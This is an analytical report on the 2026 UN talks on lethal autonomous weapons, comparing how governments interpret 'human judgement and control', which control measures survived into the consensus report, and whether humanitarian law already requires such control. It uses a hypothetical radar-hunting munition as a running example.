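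Norway, Pakistan and New Zealand feared that a single finding before launch would satisfy the new sentence, whatever happened afterwards. Israel and the United States thought that it demanded too much and that the law does not require a specific determination of compliance each time. Ireland proposed a replacement under which control could be direct or indirect, but people would have to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Ireland argued that a decision made before activation becomes less meaningful the longer the weapon operates. Brazil, Mexico, Austria and others saw merit in the proposal. Singapore replied that it seemed to require constant human control, which nobody could exercise over an air defence system with seconds to react. Germany and Finland suggested cutting the words after "judgment". Norway denied that the Irish wording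 implied constant control, arguing that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply its outcome to the weapon at that point.

The word "indirectly" also allows more people to exercise control. Czechia counted legal review, testing and the setting of target profiles among the stages at which people exercise the relevant judgement, although it ruled out handing the legal judgement itself to another autonomous system. A related paragraph let "a human" authorise changes to a weapon's mission. Belgium saw a risk that this human could be an employee of the manufacturer, so it asked for "a human operating the system" instead. In den Bosch noted, in another United Nations transcript, that the personnel who control a system may not be the same people as those in the broader chain of command.

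The final report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, contains the reversed pair. Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text when it recorded its reservations on 4 September. In den Bosch used the same pair when he presented the report to the review conference's preparatory committee a week later, although the United Nations machine transcript reads "controlling human judgment". He described it as a requirement for ensuring compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, and said that the report specifies how people exercise it. Neither speaker repeated "directly or indirectly". Those words are well documented as the Chair's proposal of 1 September, so they are good evidence of what the negotiators had in mind, but they do not prove what wording was adopted.

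### How governments read the words

Russia has accepted the importance of human control but rejects any common standard for it. In May 2025 it called "context-appropriate human judgement and control" subjective and unrelated to international law. It then listed forms of control that it considers valid, including limits on targets, duration, area and scale, timely intervention, deactivation and realistic testing. Most of these were also in the rolling text. Russia therefore objects less to the content of control than to having it decided collectively, since it wants each state to choose its own forms and methods. Under that approach, a state could choose none of the items on Russia's list and still say that it had exercised its discretion.

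Türkiye said on 1 September that it fully agreed that human control has practical value as policy. Three days later, according to the United Nations transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgement set no new standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use. Ireland, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots also say that constant direct control is not required, so that point is uncontroversial. Türkiye went further by saying that the report does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised in advance, including for self-protection and navigation. It had earlier asked that weapons be allowed to complete their missions when an enemy disrupts communications.

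Israel's view is that people can exercise judgement through the design of a system, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Israel proposed ending the Chair's sentence with "provided that the use of [LAWS] will comply with applicable IHL". This would have removed the human determination and left only a test of the outcome, which a strike that turned out to be lawful would pass even if no one had assessed that particular use beforehand.

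India was comfortable with "control and human judgement". It wanted the text to recall an earlier agreed formula, under which people make judgements in good faith on the information available to them at the time. It also said that the design of some weapons may not allow timely deactivation, and that redirecting a weapon to another target should count as an alternative to deactivating it. On this reading, users must consider whether anyone can intervene after launch, but they may use a weapon even if no one can.

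China's position is the hardest to place. It told the Group that human control should be the core of the provision and that judgement is embedded in control, which is nearly the reverse of the American view. It supported the African states, Pakistan and Mexico in asking for the original word order. But it also wanted to keep the assurance that constant control is unnecessary, and it proposed that developers incorporate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". China's 2022 paper described acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. "As needed" is a considerably weaker condition, and the Chinese delegation did not explain how to reconcile the two.

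Sri Lanka, at the other end of the range, opposed the word "indirectly" as a loophole that could let pre-mission programming replace supervision. It said that a responsible chain of command requires real-time control, but acknowledged the practical side of indirect control and welcomed attempts to reconcile the differing positions.

### The terms applied to the radar hunter

The table shows what each term requires, based on how its main supporters interpret it or, for the compromise terms, on the wording of the drafts.

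| Term | Who | When | Over what | Intervention after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The weapon's users | Up to the attack, and for Human Rights Watch at the time of the attack | Use and effects | Expected, though without constant direct control |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Commanders and operators | When they decide to use force | The decision | Not required |
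| Context-appropriate human involvement | Not specified | Before or during use | The weapon's operation | Only if the context demands it |
| Human element, human-machine interaction | Anyone | Any stage | Not specified | Not specified |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | People responsible for use, in a chain of command | Whole life cycle | Use and effects | Timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism |
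| Control and human judgement | Human beings, directly or indirectly in the Chair's proposal | Before or during use | The weapon and its anticipated effects | Disputed |

Suppose the crew launch the munition over farmland after checking maps for villages. Thirty minutes later, the enemy jams the radio link. After ninety minutes, a reconnaissance drone shows the crew that a radar vehicle has parked beside a clinic. This would probably change their decision, but they have no way to send the munition new instructions.

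On the American reading, the crew may have done everything required, because they judged the area, the time limit and the likely harm before launch. On 1 September the United States proposed measures to cancel an engagement or intervene in a weapon's operation, but only "to the extent feasible", and jamming makes them unfeasible. Britain's term probably gives the same result, because setting parameters in advance can count as involvement. The result would differ if the presence of civilians made supervision the appropriate form of involvement. India would ask whether the crew had acted in good faith on what they knew at launch.

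Human Rights Watch would object even before the jamming starts if nobody will weigh the harm to civilians when the munition finds a target. The ICRC's approach depends on whether the crew could foresee and limit the effects. A two-hour search might meet that test over empty desert but fail it over farmland with a clinic. The crew could fix this without a radio by limiting the search to a smaller area and ten minutes.

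The munition has one of the mechanisms that the December 2025 draft calls for, because it destroys itself after two hours, but the clinic is in danger after ninety minutes. The result under that draft therefore depends on whether the crew had limited the area and duration enough. Under the Chair's proposal of September 2026, a sound determination at launch would be enough on the reading that worried Norway and Pakistan. Under Ireland's version it would not, because the crew can no longer act on their judgement while the weapon is still operating.

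Engineers could program the munition to abandon its search as soon as it loses contact. China mentioned that some small systems already deactivate themselves when disconnected. This would meet most of the objections but greatly reduce the munition's military value, since the owner of an air-defence radar could defeat it with a jammer. Türkiye asked that weapons be able to complete their missions under electronic attack, which suggests the opposite design, in which the munition keeps searching after it loses contact.

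### Whether flexible terms hide the disagreement

Defenders of "context-appropriate" have a sound case, because no single method of control would suit all weapons and settings. Brazil called the term an elegant way to reflect that the control needed depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the mission. Ireland observed that a weapon on the open sea, where there are few civilians, may need less direct control than one in a city. Singapore's air defence example shows that a rule requiring a person to approve each shot would prohibit some of the least troubling weapons in service.

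Both sides of the debate have criticised flexible terms. The United States, Russia and South Korea complained in 2025 that governments understood the compromise term differently, and Sri Lanka warned in 2026 that armies could invoke the operational context to lower the level of control. Human Rights Watch added that letting the context determine how little control is enough may be backwards, because the available level of control should determine which contexts are suitable for a weapon. The American complaint is less convincing because the United States' own term, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise.

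The radar hunter is a test of the charge. The weapon, the farmland, the jamming and the clinic stay the same under every term, so differences in context cannot explain why the answers differ. The critics are right that governments are applying different standards to the same facts. Stop Killer Robots drew a useful distinction on 1 September when it said that the level of judgement and control should always be the same, namely sufficient, and that only the measures for achieving it should vary. This accommodates both the ship at sea and the drone over a city, but it does not define "sufficient", which is the point in dispute over the clinic.

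In 2025, South Korea asked for a footnote or a single page explaining the term, and Austria asked for an annex of good practices. Either would help with the vocabulary but would not resolve the case of the jammed munition unless it stated whether people must be able to act on what they learn after launch. Ireland proposed a sentence to that effect to the Group on 1 September 2026, and Israel, Singapore and Finland objected to it that afternoon.

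## How control would be exercised: the measures states accept and reject

Once the enemy had jammed the radio link, the clinic's safety depended on decisions people had made before launching the radar hunter. The Geneva drafts list measures to improve those decisions. Some limit the mission, some govern who may change or stop it, and others concern testing and training long before use.

The rolling text of 18 December 2025 by the GGE on LAWS lists five control measures in Box III and covers testing, training and accountability in Boxes IV and V. In den Bosch revised the text on 5 June 2026 and put it into a draft final report on 7 July, with the control measures in paragraph 36. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, he circulated further suggestions on 11 August. A revised draft followed on 3 September, the day before the Group adopted its report. The same measures are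 in paragraph 36, 37 or 38, depending on the version.

The table compares three of these versions. "Apparently" marks entries that rest on what delegations said about the final report or its last drafts.

| Measure | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Consensus report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Included, with number of engagements | Included | Apparently kept |
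| Restriction to military objectives by nature | Included, as "military objects" | Absent | Apparently absent |
| Responsible chain of command | Included | Included | Apparently kept |
| Human approval of changes to mission parameters | Included | Included | Absent |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Included | Included | Apparently kept |
| Testing and training | Included | Included | Apparently kept in less detail |
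| Guards against bias | Included | Included | Kept |
| Legal review after modifications | Included | Included | Absent |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not named | Included | Absent |

The evidence that the basic limits survived is indirect but fairly good. At the preparatory meeting a week after the adoption, Brazil said the report contains a baseline of measures to give effect to control and human judgement, according to the United Nations transcript, and Norway mentioned "basic measures". None of the governments that listed what had been lost mentioned the chain of command, deactivation, or the limits on targets, duration and area. However, Panama and the ICRC complained that practical guidance was missing, so the surviving wording is probably quite general.

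### Limits on targets, time, area and engagements

Under the December text, states should ensure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. One way is to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. The Group had already accepted similar limits in its 2023 report, which is probably why few delegations opposed the idea in principle.

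If the radar hunter's crew reduces its search from 100 square kilometres over two hours to 10 square kilometres over 15 minutes, area multiplied by time falls from 200 to 2.5 square-kilometre hours. If unexpected encounters with civilians are spread evenly over the original area and the two hours, the smaller search cuts their likely number to one eightieth.

The smaller area mainly protects people in fixed places, because the crew can check every building in it for a clinic or a school. The shorter time limit protects people who move, because the crew's information has less time to go out of date. This protection is incomplete, because a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses a square of this size in about five minutes. But a munition with a 15-minute limit would have been gone for over an hour by the time the radar parked beside the clinic after 90 minutes.

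No draft contains such numbers. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC pointed this out on 1 September when it argued that states could not dilute the measures any further. It also noted that the August suggestions required only that users *can* impose the limits. A munition with adjustable settings for area and time would meet that requirement even if the crew set both to the maximum. Bangladesh warned that "can limit" and "include inter alia" risked turning safeguards into options.

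Canada replied that the measures depend on the context, are not existing obligations, and need not all be applied together. The ICRC also accepted that details would vary, but it considered every measure necessary for every autonomous weapon. Under Canada's approach, a state could omit a measure that the context made unnecessary, such as a tight area limit on the open sea, but the same state would also decide when the exception applied.

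If users must be able to set limits on a weapon, engineers must build in the settings that let them do so. Under the December text, states must take the measures into account in design and development as well as use. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report omits the references to design and development.

The August suggestions had also dropped the limit on the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted it restored, and the ICRC disagreed that it merely duplicated the limit on the scale of an operation. The limit would be redundant for a single radar-hunting munition, which destroys itself in its only strike. But if a crew launched ten of them at a battery of four vehicles, limits on area, time and target type would still allow up to six to attack any other matching radar that arrived. A limit of four engagements would prevent this.

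### Military objectives by nature

The December text would also have kept weapons within a defined perimeter and restricted their use to "military objects". The ICRC treats this as a restriction to military objectives by nature, which excludes objects that become military objectives only through their use, location or intended purpose. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes it.

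Suppose the radar hunter's library holds twelve radar signatures, ten from air-defence vehicles and two from air-traffic radars that the enemy's air force shares with a civilian airport. The restriction would remove the two shared radars from the library, because they might have only civilian users by the time the munition arrived. It would not protect the clinic, because an air-defence vehicle is a military objective by nature wherever it is parked.

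The restriction was gone by July 2026, so its removal was not part of the final week's bargaining. The ICRC proposed reinserting it as paragraph 36(b) bis and asked for it again on 1 September. A government that wants the text only to restate existing law has an obvious reason to refuse, because IHL allows attacks on a bridge or a commandeered building if the other rules are met, and the ICRC itself described its proposals as additional to existing IHL.

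### Who commands, and what the weapon may change

A responsible chain of command is the least disputed measure, since armies already have one and the Group accepted the phrase in its guiding principles of 2019. The December text added that a human should assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. It also required due regard for ethical considerations, a reference missing from the final report. For the radar hunter, the measure requires an identifiable officer to assess the mission and answer for it, but does not affect what happens after launch.

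The ban on changing mission parameters would have affected the flight itself. Under the December version, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. By 3 September, the draft described such changes as "material". In den Bosch said terms like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript, although "material" does not seem much clearer.

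A later model of the radar-hunting munition might learn in flight. If it found nothing in its 10 square kilometres, it might widen the search to 40, or accept an 80 per cent match with its library when the crew had required 95. Under the deleted measure, a person would have had to approve either change. If the enemy had jammed the link, the munition would have had to keep its original settings.

Deleting the measure arguably changed little if governments read the general requirement of control and human judgement strictly. An officer who has judged the likely effects over 10 square kilometres has not judged them over 40, so the requirement should rule out the wider search anyway. But several governments have said that they do not read it strictly. The deleted measure also had a gap, because it might have allowed a crew to authorise both areas before launch. Türkiye's insistence on functions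 authorised in advance suggests this reading.

A self-destruct timer satisfies the December text's measure on deactivation, and one set to 15 minutes would have spared the clinic despite the jamming. Maat for Peace, a non-governmental organisation, asked the preparatory meeting for a stricter measure under which people could always intervene immediately.

### Testing, training and later changes

Under Box IV of the December text, states would be asked to test weapons, including in realistic simulations of operational environments, and to train their users. The box also covers unintended bias and automation bias. Unintended bias can come from the data behind a system, for example if engineers recorded radar signals only in deserts. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For example, a crew that has seen the radar-hunting weapon hit the right target in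 fifty exercises may stop checking the map for clinics.

These measures apply "in addition to" states' legal obligations, so they are good practice rather than law. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, recommended deleting that phrase because the campaign wanted the text to become a binding instrument. The campaign also welcomed the measures in Box V on understandable interfaces, instructions and training (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

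The July draft went further than the December one by calling for tests in realistic and variable operational environments, according to the ICRC. The variety matters because a munition that performs well in a desert may perform badly in a town, where buildings reflect radar signals. After the adoption, France listed the technical characteristics of testing among the subjects that still needed work. Mexico regretted the lack of firmer provisions on preventing bias and, it seems, on testing. (The English transcript has "proof", which is probably a rendering of the Spanish *pruebas*, meaning tests.)

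In den Bosch also made a small change on 3 September to a paragraph about understanding these weapons. He said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states should instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". The new wording is more realistic but less demanding, because an army might satisfy it by providing a clear manual, even if nobody in the crew has read it.

Legal reviews stayed in the text, but the provision for reviewing weapons again after they are modified was removed. The December text called for a new review whenever a modification significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. Ireland regretted the deletion, while the United States said the Group needed more time to work out when and how states should review modifications.

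The American point is practical. If the radar hunter's makers updated its library every month, a full review of each update would mean a review every month, often for trivial changes. But without any rule, a library that had twelve signatures when the lawyers approved it could have thirty a year later, and the munition could attack objects that no reviewer had considered. The word "significant" was meant to separate trivial updates from those that need review, but the Group did not agree on how to apply it.

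### Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Reliability is how often a weapon does what its users intend, and predictability is whether they can tell in advance what it will do in given conditions. For example, a radar-hunting munition might identify its target correctly in 980 of 1,000 trials. If all 20 errors occur in towns, the crew can avoid them by keeping the munition out of towns. If the errors follow no pattern, the munition is just as reliable but much less predictable, and the crew has to accept a 2 per cent risk of error on every flight. Explainability means people can give the reasons for a particular output. Traceability means investigators can reconstruct afterwards what the weapon detected and did.

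Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required all four. Brazil later said that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every previous version of the rolling text, but none of these words appears in the December 2025 version. That version addressed the same problem through testing and a requirement that users be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. The final report therefore retreated from the summer drafts on this point, but not from the December version.

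On 3 September, In den Bosch told the Group that some delegations did not regard terms in paragraph 39, almost certainly these ones, as agreed terms of IHL or as having a shared meaning. He tried to keep them by adding an explanation of what they required. The objection has some force. The rules on attack do not mention explainability, and 98 per cent reliability does not make a strike lawful or unlawful, since an error over empty desert is very different from one beside a hospital.

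The objection is a weaker reason for deleting the terms altogether. A text can recommend a technical quality without presenting it as a rule of IHL, as Box IV did with testing. Predictability also bears directly on the law, because a crew that cannot foresee where its munition will go wrong cannot estimate the expected harm to civilians. A research paper from the German parliament, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, November 2026), lists predictability as a separate criterion of effective human control, alongside understanding of the system, supervision, effective means of intervention and the attribution of responsibility.

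The loss of traceability may matter most. The final report keeps some of the idea of predictability, since In den Bosch said it requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, but it has no obvious substitute for traceability. The radar hunter destroys itself in the strike, so unless it sends a record first, investigators may never learn whether it found a real radar or mistook another transmitter for one. Armies have a practical reason to resist a strict rule, since jamming can block the transmission and a recorder that survives the explosion would add weight and cost. But the report also says that people remain accountable for these weapons, which will be hard to enforce if nobody can establish what happened.

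### The final week

By midday on 3 September many delegations thought the talks were nearly over. South Korea said the Group had reached its destination, and Canada and France were willing to accept the revised draft as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum substantive basis for moving forward. Brazil said any further dilution would be untenable.

In den Bosch had already cut a paragraph in earlier drafts that told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He did so because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the cut but did not block the text.

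The United States said it was judging the draft by much the same criteria as Switzerland. It was satisfied with the combination of prohibitions and regulation, and with the draft as a basis for further work, but not yet with how the draft treated the law. It wanted the draft to state every legal rule accurately and to make clear that everything else was not law. In den Bosch agreed that the law had to be right, but cautioned against overdoing it ("pas trop de zèle"). Russia called the draft a step in the right direction and said several points needed more work, including new wording it had not had time to study.

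Most of the bargaining after that was off the public record. In den Bosch moved the paragraphs on control to an informal meeting that evening, and UNODA's page for the session lists no formal meeting on Friday morning. On Friday afternoon the Group met briefly and then "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the work ended during the night after intense negotiations.

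According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters, at the short Friday meeting. A week later, Norway and France both listed limits on changing those parameters among the missing elements. The limits were therefore probably dropped in the last few hours.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty and is not a neutral observer, says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes. It does not say which of them opposed which provision. Austria's complaint about last-minute demands from a few delegations supports this account but does not identify the delegations. No public statement establishes who removed the parameter measure or the word "traceability".

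Both sides attribute the deletions partly to lack of time. Norway said some measures had not matured sufficiently, and the United States said the Group could not reach consensus on several subjects in the time available. This explanation is plausible for the review of modifications, which raises real questions about thresholds. It is less convincing for the bar on changing mission parameters, which had been in the text since at least December 2025 and whose wording negotiators had mostly been refining.

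Brazil, Norway, Ireland, Mexico and Cuba regretted that the report no longer included language on predictability and traceability. Norway also regretted the loss of text on human authorisation of changes to a mission, and Ireland that on the review of modified weapons. Mexico wanted a clearer definition of human judgement and control, and Cuba wanted meaningful control throughout a weapon's life cycle. All five still treated the report as a basis for further work.

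The United States judged the same report much more favourably, saying that the paragraphs explaining control and human judgement reflect "critical advances in our collective thinking". After "a few nights rest", Germany, which had also wanted more, called the report an excellent result. The ICRC welcomed the affirmation of control and human judgement but said that the report mostly recalls general rules instead of giving specific guidance to those who develop and use the weapons. For the radar hunter's crew, the ICRC's description seems more accurate, because nothing delegations have said about the report suggests that it would make the crew search 10 square kilometres instead of 100.

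## Whether the law of armed conflict already requires human control

If the general rules of armed conflict already oblige the crew using the radar-hunting munition to foresee what it may hit and to limit the harm, the crew must narrow the munition's search over farmland whether or not the 2026 consensus report mentions this. The ICRC and many governments think the rules do impose that obligation. The United States, Russia and several others agree that the rules apply but find no separate duty of human control in them.

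According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026, the Philippines' delegation saw two camps in the Group, one satisfied with existing IHL and one wanting guardrails that might go beyond it. Governments that want new rules tend to say that existing law already requires human control, while those most satisfied with existing law see the least requirement for human control in it.

### The argument from the rules on attack

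The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first issued in late 2025, contains the fullest version of the argument. In outline:

1. IHL binds people, and the states and armed groups they act for. A machine cannot carry out a legal duty.
2. Distinction, proportionality and precautions call for judgements about a particular attack.
3. The users of an autonomous weapon must make those judgements before they activate it, because nobody steps in afterwards.
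4. They can do so only if they can foresee the weapon's effects and limit them.
5. The law therefore already requires at least that much human control.

Hardly anyone disputes that the law binds people. The December 2025 rolling text by the GGE on LAWS places obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals but "not on machines". Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A munition's software may match a radar signal to one in its library, but in the ICRC's view a person must still decide whether that matching is good enough for the particular attack and location.

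The need for judgement comes from the wording of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from fighters at all times. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A hotel may therefore be a military objective while it houses troops and stop being one when they leave. Article 51 forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and both vary with place and time.

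Judging whether a person may lawfully be attacked is harder still. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record much the same thing whether the thief wanted to sell the weapons for personal gain or was helping the enemy. The law protects the thief from attack in the first case, but in the second that protection lapses for as long as the thief's participation lasts.

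The step about timing is less secure. Lawyers disagree about whether an "attack" by an autonomous weapon is each strike or the whole mission, and whether it begins at activation or only when the weapon finds a target. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that activation is their last chance to do so. It also points to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine.

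On this reading, the radar hunter's crew must assess every strike the munition could make, anywhere in its 100 square kilometres and at any time in its two hours. They must allow for changes they could reasonably foresee, which surely include a vehicle stopping beside a clinic. The crew cannot consider every combination of vehicle, road and minute, so they have to reduce the possibilities by limiting the area, the time and the targets. The control measures in the Geneva drafts therefore follow from the rules on attack.

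A government could resist the ICRC's reading by treating the whole mission as one attack. Some states already insist on assessing military advantage across an attack as a whole. If a crew launched ten munitions, it could then weigh the value of nine destroyed radars against the harm done by the tenth munition. The ICRC itself presents its reading as an argument on an unsettled point.

The requirement of foresight follows fairly naturally from the rest, because nobody can compare expected harm with expected advantage without some expectation of what the weapon will do. The ICRC likens using a weapon whose effects its user cannot anticipate to "blind firing", and says that users must understand the weapon's sensors, target profile and likely reaction to deception. Similarly, it says, the user of a satellite-guided bomb has to know how the guidance works to judge whether enemy interference will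 send the bomb astray.

Several governments reason similarly. Switzerland argued in a 2016 working paper that it was hard to conceive of an autonomous weapon that could reliably comply with all of IHL without any human control over the use of force. In 2022, 70 states told the UN General Assembly that people must exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement to ensure compliance. Brazil said on 2 September 2026 that the need for predictability and reliability stems directly from the legal need to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects (UN transcript). Pakistan argued at the same meeting that people can judge a weapon's anticipated effects only if its behaviour is predictable and consistent. Belgium had told the Group in March that commanders themselves want predictable and controllable effects because they will have to answer for what goes wrong (UN transcript).

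### The American and Russian replies

Like the ICRC, the United States starts from the premise, stated in its law-of-war manual, that the rules on attack impose obligations on people and not on weapons. It follows, and the ICRC would agree, that a weapon need not be able to tell a soldier from a farmer, as long as the person using it can use it lawfully.

States disagree about what the user must be able to do. On 2 September the US delegation objected to a paragraph asking states to ensure that people understand these weapons, saying there should be no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system because IHL contains no such norm. It was willing to accept similar wording that referred to using the weapon in compliance with the rules on attack. The United States thus accepts that people must judge an attack, but not that the law separately requires them to control or understand the weapon.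 Israel disputes a more basic point, telling the Group that the law does not require a specific determination of compliance each time.

The text of Additional Protocol I favours the view that existing law does not require human control. It requires attackers to verify targets, choose their means with care and refrain from excessive attacks, but it does not specify how much control they must have over a weapon. Many of its duties extend only to what is "feasible", and commanders have to act on the information available at the time. An artillery crew cannot control a shell after firing it, and this alone is not generally thought to make the shot unlawful.

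The history of landmines also supports this side. Landmines are crude autonomous weapons, as the ICRC accepts, because whoever steps on one sets it off. If the Protocol of 1977 had already required human control over each use of force, ordinary minefields would have breached it. Yet states wrote special rules on mines in 1980 and banned anti-personnel mines only in 1997, in a treaty that several military powers never joined. This suggests that governments did not think the general rules required such control. Supporters of a new treaty can use the same history to argue that the general rules did not protect people from mines.

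At the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegation said that human control matters but that each state should decide what form it takes, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia therefore agrees that control helps people obey the law, but denies that the law sets any common standard for it.

A dispute over one sentence in the draft shows how the Russian argument works. The sentence had said that IHL governs all weapons and applies "regardless of the technology used". In den Bosch removed those last words at American request, because some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, do depend on the technology. The United States offered to say that IHL *includes* rules that apply whatever technology is used to conduct an attack. On the afternoon of 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia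 asked for the old ending back. Russia has a good reason to want it, because if IHL covers every technology, there is no obvious gap for a treaty to fill. But the ICRC can use the same sentence to argue that the rules on attack require human judgement whatever the technology.

Both governments add that autonomy may serve the law better than human control. In a 2018 working paper, the United States argued that autonomous functions can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Russia said in a 2019 paper that autonomous weapons could lower the rate of errors and avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. The argument is serious because, if an autonomous munition harms fewer civilians than one guided by a tired operator, Article 57's duty to choose means that keep civilian harm low favours the autonomous one, and a strict rule of human control could lead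 to more deaths.

However, the argument depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that operators hit the wrong target in 50 of 1,000 strikes, spread evenly, and that an autonomous munition does so in only 20. If 100 of those strikes were in towns and all 20 of the munition's errors occurred there, its error rate in towns would be 20 per cent, against 5 per cent for the operators. The rules apply to each attack, so a commander about to attack a town cannot rely on the munition's lower overall error rate.

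The comparison is also useful only if the commander knows these figures beforehand. The accuracy argument is therefore a good objection to requiring a person to approve or guide every strike. It does little against the claim that users must be able to foresee what the weapon will do, because it relies on that foresight. Knowing how accurately a weapon hits radars is also not enough to know who is standing next to them.

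### A means of complying or a duty in itself

It is unclear whether human control is only a means of complying with IHL or a duty in itself. If it is only a means, states may replace it when they find a better one. If it is a duty, states must keep it even if a weapon could produce lawful results without it. Similarly, a driver has to hold the wheel of an ordinary car to obey a law against hitting pedestrians, but might not need to in a car that steers itself. A law requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel would apply in both cars.

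The December 2025 text leaned towards treating human control as a means of complying with the law. It said that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the weapons' use and effects comply. In 2019 the Group had called human judgement "essential in order to ensure" compliance. "Needed" and "essential" imply that nothing else would ensure compliance, but human control could stop being necessary. Switzerland's 2016 paper tied its doubts to the robotics and artificial intelligence of the day, and better technology could in principle answer them.

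If a crew launches the radar hunter without looking at a map, and by luck it destroys an enemy radar in an empty field, the crew has still broken the law. Article 57 obliged them to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take precautions. IHL therefore regulates conduct as well as results, and the United States, which accepts feasible precautions as customary law, does not dispute this. But the crew violated a duty of care, which explains the breach without a separate rule on human control.

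In the other case, the crew launches a well-tested munition over a stretch of sea that the navy has cleared of civilian ships. Nobody can recall the munition, but the crew knows what it will attack and for how long, and no civilians are within its reach. The ICRC's argument from existing law gives little reason to condemn this launch. The ICRC also wants people to supervise autonomous weapons and be able to intervene in time, but it proposes these requirements as rules for a new treaty. Its argument from existing law therefore supports a duty to control a weapon's effects but leaves open whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon after launch.

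Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. After 90 minutes, the reconnaissance drone shows the crew a radar beside a clinic, so the danger has become apparent, but they cannot stop the attack because the link is jammed. Someone who sees control as a duty would say that the crew should never have put themselves in that position. Someone who disagrees would reply that the rule requires people to do what they can, and that armies have long used missiles they cannot recall.

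The better answer probably depends on which weapons the crew could have chosen earlier. If their unit also had a munition with a jam-resistant link, and they could have used it with little disadvantage, the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons strongly suggests that they should have used it. The US manual comes close to this position. It says that precautions may matter more for weapons with more sophisticated autonomous functions, and may include monitoring the weapon or building in automatic deactivation. So even on the American view, the law can require a crew to keep some control when that is feasible and would spare civilians.

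The disagreement is therefore narrower than the speeches suggest. The Protocol seems to require foresight in every attack that could endanger civilians, because nobody can estimate expected harm without it. It requires the power to intervene only when circumstances make that a feasible precaution. This seems the best reading, though it gives neither side all that it wants. Its obvious weakness is that an army that never buys a jam-resistant link can say in every battle that recalling the munition was not feasible, and Article 57 only loosely obliges it to buy one.

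### What membership of Additional Protocol I changes

Türkiye distinguished most sharply between parties to Additional Protocol I and other states. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegation pointed out on 4 September 2026 that Türkiye is not a party to the protocol, while recording its reservations about the word "must" and about customary law.

Türkiye's reservation about custom matters more than its reservation about the treaty, because the ICRC bases each step of its argument on customary rules as well as on the Protocol. A state therefore cannot escape the argument just by staying outside the treaty. Türkiye refused to let its consent to the text count as evidence that the text's wording had become custom, but it did not deny that distinction or proportionality is customary law. This is a more modest position than rejecting the customary rules themselves, and a reasonable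 one for a government joining a consensus late at night.

Two days earlier, Türkiye had proposed a clause stating that the elements do not create, alter or expand any state's rights or obligations. It had also asked the Group to change "must" to "should" in several paragraphs. In den Bosch cautioned against both adding such a clause and changing many verbs for the same purpose, which he compared to wearing both braces and a belt.

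The other non-parties handle the Protocol differently. The United States often uses it as a drafting standard. Its delegation cited Article 59, which forbids attacks on undefended places "by any means whatsoever", to support its wording on technology, and noted that the article binds parties to the Protocol. India asked for the prohibitions to follow more closely the rules on attack that apply to parties. It also wanted the paragraph on legal reviews to refer to states' "existing" obligations, to make clear that these differ.

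The table lists these governments alongside some that have joined the Protocol. The last column summarises what each has told the Group about human control and the law.

| State | Party to Additional Protocol I | View of what the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | People must follow the rules on attack; no separate norm of control or of understanding the weapon |
| Israel | No | No specific determination of compliance each time |
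| India | No | Good-faith judgement on available information; wording limited to existing obligations |
| Türkiye | No | No standard of control beyond existing IHL |
| Pakistan | No | Lawful judgement depends on predictable and reliable behaviour |
| Russia | Yes | Control helps ensure compliance; each state chooses its form |
| China | Yes | Human control should be the core of the provision |
| Brazil | Yes | Users must be able to anticipate and limit effects |

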